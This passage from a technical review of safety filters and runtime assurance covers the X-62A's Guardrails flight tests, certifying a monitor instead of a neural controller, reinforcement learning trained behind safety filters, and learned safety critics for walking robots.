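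Guardrails sits between the pilot's stick and the computers that move the control surfaces. The X-62A converts the stick's pitch command into a requested load, Guardrails adjusts this load and the requested roll rate, and the aircraft's existing software carries out the result. Because of this position, Guardrails can use a very simple model that treats the jet as a point and ignores the wind. The team tuned the backup turn using simulation and pilots' comments on how it felt.

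Guardrails enforces the load limit without simulation. In the model, the actual load follows the requested load with a delay but never overshoots it, so Guardrails only has to keep requests between 0.2 and 4 g.

### Pilots attack the limits

The team flew 14 test points in five flights and reports success in all of them. In the six tests that Singletary and colleagues describe in detail, the pilots deliberately flew at the limits.

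| Limits enforced | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g | The load passed the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Both limits held, and the jet bounced mildly near them |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 s to roll towards it | The jet turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
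| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once in a shallow descent | The jet banked to about 60° and pulled up, and both limits held |
| All three kinds | Attacked the fence, turned away, then attacked it again while descending | Fence and floor held, and Guardrails capped the requested pull-up at 4 g |
| All three kinds, for 10 minutes | Attacked repeatedly | Fence and floor held, and the load slightly passed its limit |

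The 100% success rate includes small violations of the load limit, which happened because the model doesn't include the overshoot in the real controls. Singletary and colleagues suggest either a better model or a margin on the requested load, which would slightly reduce the pilot's freedom.

The bouncing near the altitude limits shows another trade-off. While the pilot kept pushing towards the limit, control shifted rapidly back and forth between pilot and backup, a milder form of the chattering that switching filters produce. A steeper change in λ would have reduced this but left the pilot less control near the limit, and the team chose to keep the pilot's influence. λ stayed below 1 throughout the altitude test, so the pilot always had some control. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, which Singletary and colleagues acknowledge is conservative.

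In some of the tests, the jet lost speed rapidly. This was dangerous because Guardrails neither controlled the airspeed nor enforced a limit on it. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on the pitch angle and the angle of attack.

Although *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents the filter as suitable for AI controllers too, all its flight results come from human pilots. The theorem applies to any source of commands that meets its conditions, and ordinary neural networks usually do. But a network can change its commands faster than a hand on a stick, which would put more strain on the simple model of the controls. Pilots who attack a limit on purpose are a demanding test, but they try only the attacks that occur to them. (Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that sells this kind of technology.)

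Two other projects come closer to combining a learned agent with a modern filter. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) placed a barrier-function filter over a neural controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A (*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*). Their safety proof also assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however large. In 2026, engineers on the HAVE HOLIDAYS project installed an outside developer's autonomous agent on the real aircraft to test rules meant to keep it within its operators' limits (AVweb, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

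### Certifying the monitor instead of the network

The X-62A is an experimental aircraft that carries a safety pilot. An aircraft in regular service would need certification, and James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems.

Testing alone is not enough, because engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours. A thousand jets flying day and night would take some 340 years to log that many hours. Retraining the network would produce a new controller, and the testing would have to start over.

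ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, offers a way around the problem. The first version (2017) was for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision broadened it to other aircraft systems. The standard separates a "complex function", which engineers can't fully verify, from a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Only the monitor, switch and recovery functions have to meet the level of assurance required for the possible accident. An authority would certify that the aircraft remains safe whatever the network does, without certifying the network itself. Following the standard doesn't guarantee approval, since the authority still decides whether the evidence is good enough for a particular aircraft.

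This is more convincing when the trusted parts are simple. A safety trip compares a measurement with a fixed number, and engineers can check that comparison almost completely. Guardrails simulates a turn with an eight-variable model, so engineers also have to check the model, the backup and the computing time. A predictive filter adds an optimiser that might not find a plan. Filters that leave the task policy more freedom tend to be harder to verify, and therefore harder to certify.

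The trips on the X-62A also rely on a human pilot on board, who takes control at the end of the recovery. An unmanned aircraft has no such pilot, so its designers need an automatic recovery that works from every state in which a trip can fire, and they also have to verify that it does.

Even a perfect filter doesn't make the network perform well. If the filter has to step in every few seconds, the aircraft stays safe but can't carry out its mission. For this reason, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues include a failed mission in their list of accidents, along with injury, damage on the ground, loss of the aircraft and flight into prohibited airspace.

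### When the filter is the hazard

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues mainly study what can go wrong in a system where a filter guards a neural network. They analysed Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test on the X-62A or a Learjet. In the test, a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A barrier-function filter keeps the wingman away from the leader and inside a geofence, safety trips monitor the airframe's limits, and a safety pilot can take over at any time.

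Their method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. Analysts take each signal that one part of the system sends to another, and ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early, too late, or too long or short. Applied to the filter, this turned up several ways in which it could cause or permit an accident:

- **It fails.** The filter may produce no command, or find no safe one. It then has to send an error signal, and a selector has to give the safety pilot control automatically.
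- **It misjudges a command.** It may let an unsafe command through or change a safe one. The designers have to decide how often each mistake is acceptable.
- **Its correction is dangerous.** A turn away from the leader could overload the airframe, take the jet outside its flight envelope or injure the pilot.
- **It starts too late.** The crew can enter a new geofence during the flight, and the new line could be too close for the jet to turn away in time. The analysis calls for a check of the starting position before the filter receives the new fence.
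- **It has bad data.** The leader transmits its position. If that position is wrong, the filter keeps the wingman away from a place where the leader isn't.
- **The crew overestimates it.** The filter doesn't enforce softer rules, such as staying out of the turbulent air behind the leader, and the safety pilot has to know this.

Bad data is a serious problem in this design because the neural network, the filter, the trips and the crew all receive the same position reports. A single wrong report could cause the network to steer towards the leader and prevent the filter from detecting the danger. The F-16 crashes in and off South Korea involved the same kind of shared failure. A second, independent measurement of the leader's position would help more than a second filter that used the same reports.

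The layers can also interfere with each other. The trips end the test whenever the jet crosses one of their limits, so the filter has to keep the jet some distance inside them. A wider gap leads to fewer interrupted tests but restricts the network more. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues do not specify the size of the gap, the acceptable error rates or how often the filter must run. They identify hazards and requirements but do not estimate probabilities.

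Engineers can measure a protection system's false alarms by running it without connecting it to the controls. In Have Raider, an earlier X-62A project with a conventional autopilot, Auto ACAS only recorded when it would have taken over, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. Engineers could compare such a record with what happened in flight and count the interventions that would have been unnecessary.

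### VENOM: ordinary F-16s

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, but the VENOM programme adds AI control to ordinary F-16s. In 2024 the Air Force planned to convert six. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reported in July that the first jet with the new equipment had flown. A human pilot stays on board and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

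Valpiani, now a DARPA programme manager, says the conversion leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, so the jet's built-in limits on load and angle of attack presumably still apply to the AI's commands. Auto GCAS would too, if the jets carry it. D'Urso doesn't mention an equivalent of the X-62A's safety trips. If there is none, the pilot has to notice more of the dangers without help, and has less time to do so in a fast manoeuvre.

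The new flights also change how the agents get information about other aircraft. During ACE, they received their opponent's position as data. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used a real airborne sensor instead. It completed 27 intercepts of a live target, a T-38 jet, over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). VENOM automates the F-16's sensors as well as its flight controls, and DARPA's follow-on to ACE, which uses the VENOM jets, aims at combat between several aircraft with incomplete information. A collision filter for such flights can't assume that every other aircraft will transmit its position, so it will also have to use sensor data and allow for targets that the sensor measures badly or misses.

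## Training a policy with the filter switched on

Many projects train the policy first and add the filter afterwards. The agents on the X-62A, for example, learned to dogfight in simulators, and the aircraft's safety trips then guarded them in flight. The alternative is to leave the filter on during training, so that the policy explores only what the filter allows. This is the only sensible choice when training on a real machine. It is optional in a simulator, where many researchers have reported that filtering interferes with learning and makes the final policy worse.

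*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loss is avoidable. A policy that learns behind an ideal filter can be as good as the best safe policy. Real filters and learning algorithms fall short of the ideal in several ways, and other experiments have measured the resulting loss.

### The filtered decision problem

Oh and colleagues start from a Markov decision process and add a failure set F, which the machine must have zero probability of entering. This condition is stricter than a harm budget, which would allow a rare crash. The best safe policy earns the most reward among all policies that meet the condition.

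Call an action safe in state s if every state it might lead to lies in the maximal safe set M. A *perfect filter* is a rule φ that turns the proposed action a into the executed action φ(s, a), and for every state in M it has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second property makes the filter least-restrictive. A perfect filter can be a switching filter or a projecting one, because the definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one.

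The *filtered decision problem* treats the filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action a, the machine carries out φ(s, a), and the learner receives the resulting reward and next state. It needs no information about the filter because it can learn the filter's effects from these outcomes.

As an example, take a delivery robot at a junction with three routes. The filter's backup always takes the detour.

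| Proposed route | Points, no filter | Points, perfect filter | Points, overcautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge (the robot may fall) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Narrow path (safe) | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Detour (safe) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A robot that trains with the perfect filter on learns to take the narrow path and earns 8 points, the most that any safe policy can earn. A robot that trains without a filter learns to take the ledge. If engineers add the perfect filter afterwards, this robot keeps trying to take the ledge, the filter keeps sending it on the detour, and it earns 5 points.

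### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

The theorem has three parts. First, the machine never leaves M during training, whatever the learner proposes. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one. Third, a policy whose score in the filtered problem is within ε of the best possible is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on when the policy is used.

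The last part rests on a short argument. Write V(s) for the highest total reward obtainable from state s behind the filter, with each future step discounted by a factor γ below 1. Then

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. It never produces an unsafe one, and it produces every safe one, because proposing a safe action is enough to get it. So the equation is the same as

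V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] },

which defines the value of the best safe policy. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, and the two values must be equal in every state of M. In short, the filter lets every safe action through, so no safe policy is lost.

Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued that a shielded agent converges to the best behaviour available with its shield on. Oh and colleagues add that, with a perfect filter, no safe policy could do better.

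If the filter allows only some of the safe actions, the maximum in the same equation runs over fewer actions, and the learner converges to the best policy within that smaller set. The lost reward depends on the task. In the example, the robot loses 3 of its 8 points to the overcautious filter, but it would lose none if the detour were the best route anyway. A filter that lets some unsafe actions through no longer guarantees safety, and training may increase the danger, since a learner will favour those actions if they earn high rewards.

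The filter must also respond the same way whenever the policy proposes the same action in the same state. A filter that latches its backup or stores a committed trajectory breaks this condition, as does the quadrotor's filter that redrew its safe set in mid-flight. For a latch or a stored plan, the remedy is to show the learner the filter's internal state, as Alshiekh and colleagues required for shields.

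The theorem covers only the end result of learning, not its speed, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. It doesn't apply to a policy that later runs without its filter.

### Two tasks in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. Their two-wheeled robot, Car, had to stay inside a square wall. In the *Goal* task, it had to drive to a target without touching any of four pillars. In the *Circle* task, it earned reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle.

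The robot has 40 sensor readings in one task and 72 in the other, far too many for a grid, so Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to act as a backup and to estimate how safe each situation is. The next section explains the training method. They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter uses the network's safety estimate directly. The rollout-based filter simulates the learned backup, as in model predictive shielding, and checks whether it can slow the robot almost to a standstill within 100 steps.

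Oh and colleagues trained a policy behind each filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, they also trained ordinary SAC, with no protection except that an attempt ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which works with a harm budget. They trained each method for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, using five random seeds.

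The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, because its network makes errors, but fewer than with SAC or CPO. On Goal, both filtered policies earned about as much reward as ordinary SAC. On Circle, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than all the others. CPO lagged far behind within the training budget. When Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence, it caught up on Goal but not on Circle.

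The comparison with SAC is the most informative because the filtered policies used the same algorithm. CPO would probably have been slower in any case, since its network had 64 units per layer instead of 256 and it can't reuse old data as SAC can.

The tests agree with the theorem but don't strictly confirm it, because neither filter is perfect and the best possible scores on these tasks are unknown. The rollout-based filter, for example, protects only the states from which its learned backup can stop. The theorem also can't explain the higher return on Circle. Removing a filter never lowers the best achievable return, so ordinary SAC must have got stuck on a worse policy.

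The filter's networks also had to be trained, which took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training. That much training is reasonable if engineers can reuse the filter for many tasks with the same robot and the same dangers, as Oh and colleagues propose. If the filter is used for only one task, most of the learning takes place before its protection exists.

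### How a correction can spoil a good plan

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that projecting a learned action onto the safe set generally loses optimality. Their argument is easiest to follow with a two-wheeled robot. Let L and R be the commands to its left and right wheels, and suppose the cost of a step is

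(1 − L)² + 4(R − L)².

The first term penalizes driving slowly, and the second penalizes veering off course. With no limits, the best choice is L = R = 1. Suppose safety requires L to be at most 0.5. A projecting filter moves the proposal L = R = 1 to the nearest safe point, L = 0.5, R = 1. The robot veers, and the total penalty is 1.25, five times the 0.25 at the best safe choice, L = R = 0.5.

Gros and colleagues show that this can happen even with correct value estimates in *Q-learning*, where the program estimates the long-run value of each action and picks the best. Their remedy is to choose the best action from only the safe ones, instead of picking the best overall and then correcting it.

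The two results are compatible. Gros and colleagues' Q-learner estimates values for the system without a filter, where L = R = 1 is best. In Oh and colleagues' filtered problem, proposing (1, 1) has a cost of 1.25 and proposing (0.5, 0.5) has a cost of 0.25, so the policy learns to propose the second. The loss therefore comes from learning values for the unfiltered system and then acting with the filter on. Gros and colleagues say that the size of the loss depends on the problem, and they don't estimate how large it usually is.

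### Recording the proposed or the executed action

A learner stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. When the filter has stepped in, the learner could store either the action the policy proposed or the one the filter applied instead.

Oh and colleagues' convergence argument requires the proposed action, since in the filtered problem that is the learner's move and everything after it is the environment's response. Gros and colleagues arrive at the same rule for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly in whatever direction raises the reward. For a policy π that picks actions at random, they prove that the correct direction is the average of

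∇ log π(u_task | x) · A(x, u).

The first factor is the change in the policy that makes the proposal u_task more likely in state x. The second is the *advantage*, which measures how much better than average the executed action u turned out to be. The formula therefore requires both the proposal and its actual consequences.

Storing the executed action is tempting, because that is what the machine did. But suppose the policy draws the left-wheel command from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the filter cuts it to 0.5. The basic update moves the mean in proportion to

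(stored action − mean)/0.1².

For a typical proposal, this has a magnitude of about 10, but for the executed action it is −50, because the policy would almost never have chosen 0.5. The mean jumps towards 0.5 if the step went better than average, and away from 0.5, deeper into the region that the filter blocks, if it went worse.

The clearest evidence on this comes from *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). The study trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using SAC or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method, with ten random seeds for each setting. In the docking task, the filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached its target. The table gives the results for PPO on two-dimensional docking, with a switching filter that used a precomputed safe set.

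| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Overrides per attempt, filter on | Violations per attempt, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, proposed action stored | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, proposed action stored, penalty for overrides | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action stored | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

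The agents that stored the executed action never docked. The filter overrode them at practically every step when it was on. Without it, they broke the speed limit at practically every step, and their attempts ended after about 18 steps.

*Off-policy* algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions that another controller chose, so the executed action is a valid record. On the pendulum, SAC agents that stored it did as well as any others, with or without the filter. In the docking test with the same filter, SAC hardly ever succeeded under any scheme, so that test doesn't show which scheme is better. Storing only the executed action leaves the learner with no data on the blocked actions. It may overestimate their value and keep proposing them, which brings back the problem Gros and colleagues describe. Hamilton and colleagues suggest storing two records, the real step and an estimate of what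 the blocked action would have done, but they didn't test this.

### Penalising interventions

Storing the proposed action also has a weakness. If the filter caps the left wheel at 0.5, proposals of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 all produce the same motion and the same reward, so the learner can't tell which was closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The policy can drift far into the blocked region, where small random variations never reach a safe action that might have earned a higher reward.

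The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as

α · ‖u_task − u‖²,

where α sets its weight. With α = 1, proposing 0.6 costs 0.01 and proposing 1.0 costs 0.25, so the learner again has a reason to move towards the safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often beat both a fixed penalty and none.

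With a perfect filter, a penalty for triggering it doesn't change the best achievable result. Any policy that triggers the filter could be replaced by one that proposes the corrected actions itself, which would move the machine in the same way and earn the same reward without the penalty. But in practice, a learner explores by adding randomness to its actions. If the best action lies right at the filter's limit, about half of its random variations fall beyond the limit and incur the penalty, so a heavy penalty pushes the policy back from the limit.

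Another way to inform the learner is to build the projection into the policy and compute how changes to the proposed action would alter the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this approach has the same optimum as treating the filter as part of the environment. Aliasing does more harm here, because some changes have a computed effect of exactly zero. When they added a suitable penalty, this approach matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments, but it needs extra computation and a differentiable filter.

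In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how a policy is affected by the weight of the penalty on the filter's corrections. A simulated Crazyflie quadrotor with 12 state variables had to fly a figure of eight that went slightly beyond its permitted area. They trained policies with PPO and a predictive safety filter, starting each attempt in a state the filter could certify. They then tested the policies with the filter on and off, where a perfect score was 250.

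| Training | Score, filter on | Score, filter off | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

Policies trained without the filter scored lower when it was switched on, as expected from the theory. Filtered training with α = 1 scored about 7% higher than ordinary training but only 2% higher than the best version with a violation penalty, and the 2% difference is well within the spread of the results. It also cut the rate of change of the commands by more than half compared with ordinary training, so the drone chattered less. At α = 100 the score dropped again. The few remaining violations occurred because the filter used soft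 constraints.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie. With the filter on in every flight, the policy that had trained behind a filter with α = 1 scored 316 out of 375. The policy with ordinary training scored 264, and the one trained with a violation penalty scored 312. A simple penalty, with no filter during training, therefore produced most of the gain over ordinary training. But the penalty did not make the training itself safe. In the simulator, the policy with the violation penalty broke a limit in 14.3% of its training steps, compared with 6.3% for the policy trained behind the filter.

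Hamilton and colleagues give a reason to treat such comparisons with care. When they tried to replicate studies of safe learning, almost all the reported improvements disappeared once the conditions were equal. Common faults were to give only the safe learner favourable starting states, and to make the unsafe learner continue after an unrecoverable failure. The quadrotor comparison has something of both. Only the filtered policies trained from certified starting states, and an attempt didn't end when an unfiltered policy broke a limit. (Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had tried ending it there, but the unfiltered policies then failed to converge.)

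### Taking the filter away

A policy trained only with a filter on may rely on it. The quadrotor policy with α = 1 scored 214 with the filter and 31 without. This is consistent with the theorem, because proposing a dangerous action that the filter always corrects is as good as proposing the corrected action. The policy with α = 10 scored 211 either way, but it still broke the limits without the filter, as did every other policy in the study.

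Hamilton and colleagues tested each agent with the filter on and off, and found that agents sometimes came to depend on it. On two-dimensional docking with a filter that simulated its backup, PPO agents docked in 92% of attempts with the filter and 34% without. A penalty for overrides narrowed the gap to 73% with the filter and 46% without. In the three-dimensional version, agents with the penalty did equally well with the filter on or off. Even within one setting, whether agents became dependent varied with the random seed.

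Success rate alone can also miss an agent's dependence on the filter for safety. In the docking table above, the agents that trained with the filter on and without a penalty docked 83% of the time after the filter was removed, nearly as often as before. But they broke the speed limit about 155 times in an average attempt of 230 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues rank training methods by how well the agents perform without a filter. The most consistent method was to train without one and penalise violations. Filtered training with a penalty for overrides came second, though it was often first for PPO. Oh and colleagues always keep the filter on, so their theorem applies to a different situation. The ranking is more relevant to a team that intends to remove the filter after training.

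### Learning to play within the limits

An opponent can exploit a robot's caution as well as its recklessness. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) studied this with a touchdown game for four-legged Unitree Go2 robots. In one version, each robot tries to be first to reach the far end of a small field. In the other, one robot attacks and the other defends. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

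Wu and colleagues first trained a filter to withstand a worst-case opponent, then trained the players with the filter on and no penalty for overrides. They also extended Oh and colleagues' theorem to two players. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. When two policies are in equilibrium behind perfect filters, the filtered policies are also in equilibrium in the unfiltered game, but only if both players commit to safe play. If a player could do better in the unfiltered game by switching to another safe policy, the filter would pass that policy unchanged, so the same switch would help in the filtered game, and the original pair would not be in equilibrium.

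The players trained with the filter on won 76.5% of their simulated games with equal roles and 77.5% of those with an attacker and a defender. Wu and colleagues compared them with four methods that trained without a filter, then added the finished filter to those policies.

| Training method | Wins, equal roles | Same, filter added later | Wins, attack and defence | Same, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
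| Game ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Harm budget with an adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the game with equal roles, adding the filter after training made play safer and changed win rates by less than eight percentage points. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by between 10 and 22 points. These policies kept proposing unsafe moves, and each override interrupted their play. Wu and colleagues conclude that a player trained with the filter on learns to work with it and to choose tactics that avoid needless overrides. Such a player also developed feints and sudden turns earlier in training.

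The docking agents trained without a penalty did not learn to avoid overrides, and the filter overrode them 242 times per attempt. This is probably because an override in the game gives the opponent an advantage, while an override in docking only holds the spacecraft near the speed limit, which is a quick way to approach the target. A learner stops triggering the filter only when the corrections are worse for it than what it could have done itself, or when a penalty makes them worse.

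Even with the filter, the best players committed a violation in 10% to 12% of simulated games. On a real robot against a human, the filtered policy succeeded in seven of ten rounds as attacker and seven of ten as defender, with three violations in total. The best rival, which had no filter, succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender. With so few rounds, that difference could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how far the equilibrium result holds when the filter is imperfect.

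### Safe resets

Learning takes many attempts, and the theorem assumes that each one begins inside M, but a randomly chosen starting state may lie outside it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore drew a random state, checked whether the filter's optimiser could find a safe plan from it, and drew again if it couldn't. This greatly sped up learning, because the drone didn't waste attempts on states from which the filter couldn't keep it safe.

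A real robot can't jump to a new starting state, so somebody usually has to carry it back. Begzadic, Shinde and colleagues designed a filter that returns the robot to its base without help (*Back to Base*, 2025). It uses the value function of a *reach-avoid* problem, which asks whether the robot can reach a target region, such as a charging station, by a given time without a failure on the way. The filter changes the task policy's actions as little as possible while keeping that return possible. For example, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s and 30 seconds left may be at most 30 m from its base, and the permitted distance shrinks as time runs out. Begzadic and colleagues used the filter with a modified version of SAC to train a cart to swing up its pole.

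The automatic return restricts exploration more than safety alone would, because the robot has to stay within reach of home. The filter's response also depends on the time left, so the policy being trained should receive the remaining time as an input.

### When filtering speeds up learning

Filtering can make learning faster or slower, depending partly on the task. On Circle, the reward for speed drives an untrained robot towards the wall, so the rollout-based filter replaced many crashes with useful practice. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the pillars anyway, so the filter made little difference to learning speed.

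The benefit of a filter also depends on the learning algorithm. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more from a filter than SAC did. PPO mostly repeats and refines what its current policy does, so it benefits from being steered towards success. SAC rewards trying new actions, which a filter prevents near the boundary. Hamilton and colleagues also found that switching filters led to better final policies than projecting ones. They attribute this to the learner collecting more varied data, because a switching filter doesn't intervene until the last moment.

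*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, where longer waits are better. Without the filter and its accompanying penalty, the average wait fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on a cart and pole, and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds on a quadrotor. Since both were removed together, either could be responsible for the shorter waits.

In a simulator, the filter's computing time can cancel the gain from needing fewer training steps. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' filtered drone passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than the unfiltered one, but each step took five times as long to compute, so it needed about twice the computing time. On a real drone, steps run in real time, so the saving in steps would shorten training by the same factor.

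Filtered training therefore makes most sense when the policy learns on real hardware, when the task pushes it towards its limits, and when a filter that blocks few safe actions will stay on afterwards. The last condition is hard to guarantee because filters can fail in service, as Auto GCAS did when the F-16 at Osan lost power. A policy that relies on its filter is most dangerous when the filter fails. Penalising the policy for corrections during training reduces that risk, and testing it in a simulator with the filter switched off shows how much risk remains.

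## Learned safety filters on walking robots and other complex systems

A four-legged robot such as the Unitree Go2 has 36 state variables: six for the body's position and orientation, twelve for the leg joints, and a rate of change for each of these 18. At 100 points per variable, a grid for the exact value function would need 10⁷² entries. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gameplay Filters* that earlier filters for legged robots relied on simplified models. Those models hold only near a steady gait, so the filters stop working when a shove disrupts it. Several groups have instead trained one neural network to evaluate safety and another to act as the backup.

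### How a safety critic learns

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. It trains a *safety critic*, a network that takes a state and a proposed action and estimates the risk of a later violation, giving more weight to violations that would happen sooner. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a learned recovery policy acts instead. The critic first trains on recorded data that includes violations, so the robot doesn't have to cause as many itself. But a critic of this kind learns only from whether violations occur, so it treats near misses and wide misses alike.

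Newer methods train the critic on a margin instead. As with the quadrotor, let l(x) be positive while the robot is within its limits and negative once it has failed. The critic's score Q(x, u) estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes action u in state x and then acts as safely as it can. In the form that Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use, the score should satisfy

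Q(x, u) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) },

where x′ is the next state and the discount γ is slightly below 1. This is the *discounted safety Bellman equation*. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future rewards, but the minimum here keeps the worst moment, however well the rest of the run goes. To train the critic, a program takes a recorded step, works out the right-hand side with the current network, and adjusts the network to bring its score closer to the result. A second network, the learned backup, supplies the maximum by learning to output whichever action the critic scores highest.

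Without the discount, training could settle on a wrong solution. At γ = 1, a network that output −100 for every state would satisfy the equation exactly, as long as no margin is ever that low, because the smaller of l(x) and −100 is always −100. At γ = 0.98, the right-hand side for a state with a margin of 1 is −97.98, so training pulls the false score up. The equation then has only one solution, and each round of exact updates shrinks the largest error by at least 2%.

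The discount also distorts that solution. Suppose the margin is 1 while the robot is upright and −1 after a fall. If an unavoidable fall is k steps away, the correct score is −1, but the equation gives 1 − 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.98, this is positive when the fall is 35 or more steps away, so a robot that is certain to fall can pass the test.

Nguyen and colleagues, and also He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, use a version whose error is on the cautious side. It has a second margin m(x), which is positive only when the robot has reached a target, such as a stable stance:

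V(x) = (1 − γ)·min{ l(x), m(x) } + γ·min{ l(x), max{ m(x), V(x′) } }.

With margins of ±1 again, a robot that will fall before reaching the target always scores −1, while one that will reach it safely in k steps scores 2γᵏ − 1. At γ = 0.98, the filter would needlessly stop a robot 35 steps from its stance because its score would be negative. He and colleagues set γ to 0.999999, which makes this effect negligible.

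Even with a suitable equation, a positive score does not prove that a state is safe, because the network satisfies the equation only approximately, and only for the kinds of states in its training data. Each training target contains the network's own score for the next state, so an error in one score spreads to the states that lead there. The backup also searches for the action with the highest score, so it tends to find actions whose scores are too high. On a grid, finer spacing reduces the error predictably, but a larger network or more data is not guaranteed to do so.

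### The gameplay filter

Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't rely on the critic's score when the robot is walking. They train a backup and an adversary against each other in a physics simulator. The adversary learns to make the robot fall by pushing anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 5 kg. A fall means any part other than a foot touches the ground. The backup learns to reach a low four-legged stance, which a simple controller can then hold.

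On the real robot, the filter works like model predictive shielding with an added adversary. It simulates the task policy's action followed by up to three seconds of the backup, with the adversary pushing the robot throughout. The task policy keeps control only if the simulated robot reaches the stance without falling. One simulated run is enough in principle, because a backup that withstands the worst disturbance also withstands every other. The simulations ran on one core of a laptop processor, which the robot queried over a wireless link about 3.5 times a second.

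Nguyen and colleagues tested the gameplay filter on a Ghost Robotics S40 walking robot. They pulled the robot with a rope and, in separate trials, had it cross a slope and foam mounds, although the simulated training had used only flat ground. The task policy was a hand-written walking controller, and the filter had no camera. They compared the gameplay filter with one that switched to the backup controller when the critic's score fell below a threshold.

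| Ghost Robotics S40 | Gameplay filter | Critic's score only | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with tugs, no fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Single tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Lowest peak force in a run with a fall | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Backup in control during tugs | 17% | 10% | – |
| Runs on rough ground, no fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Backup in control on rough ground | 19% | 22% | – |
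| Time to cross rough ground | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

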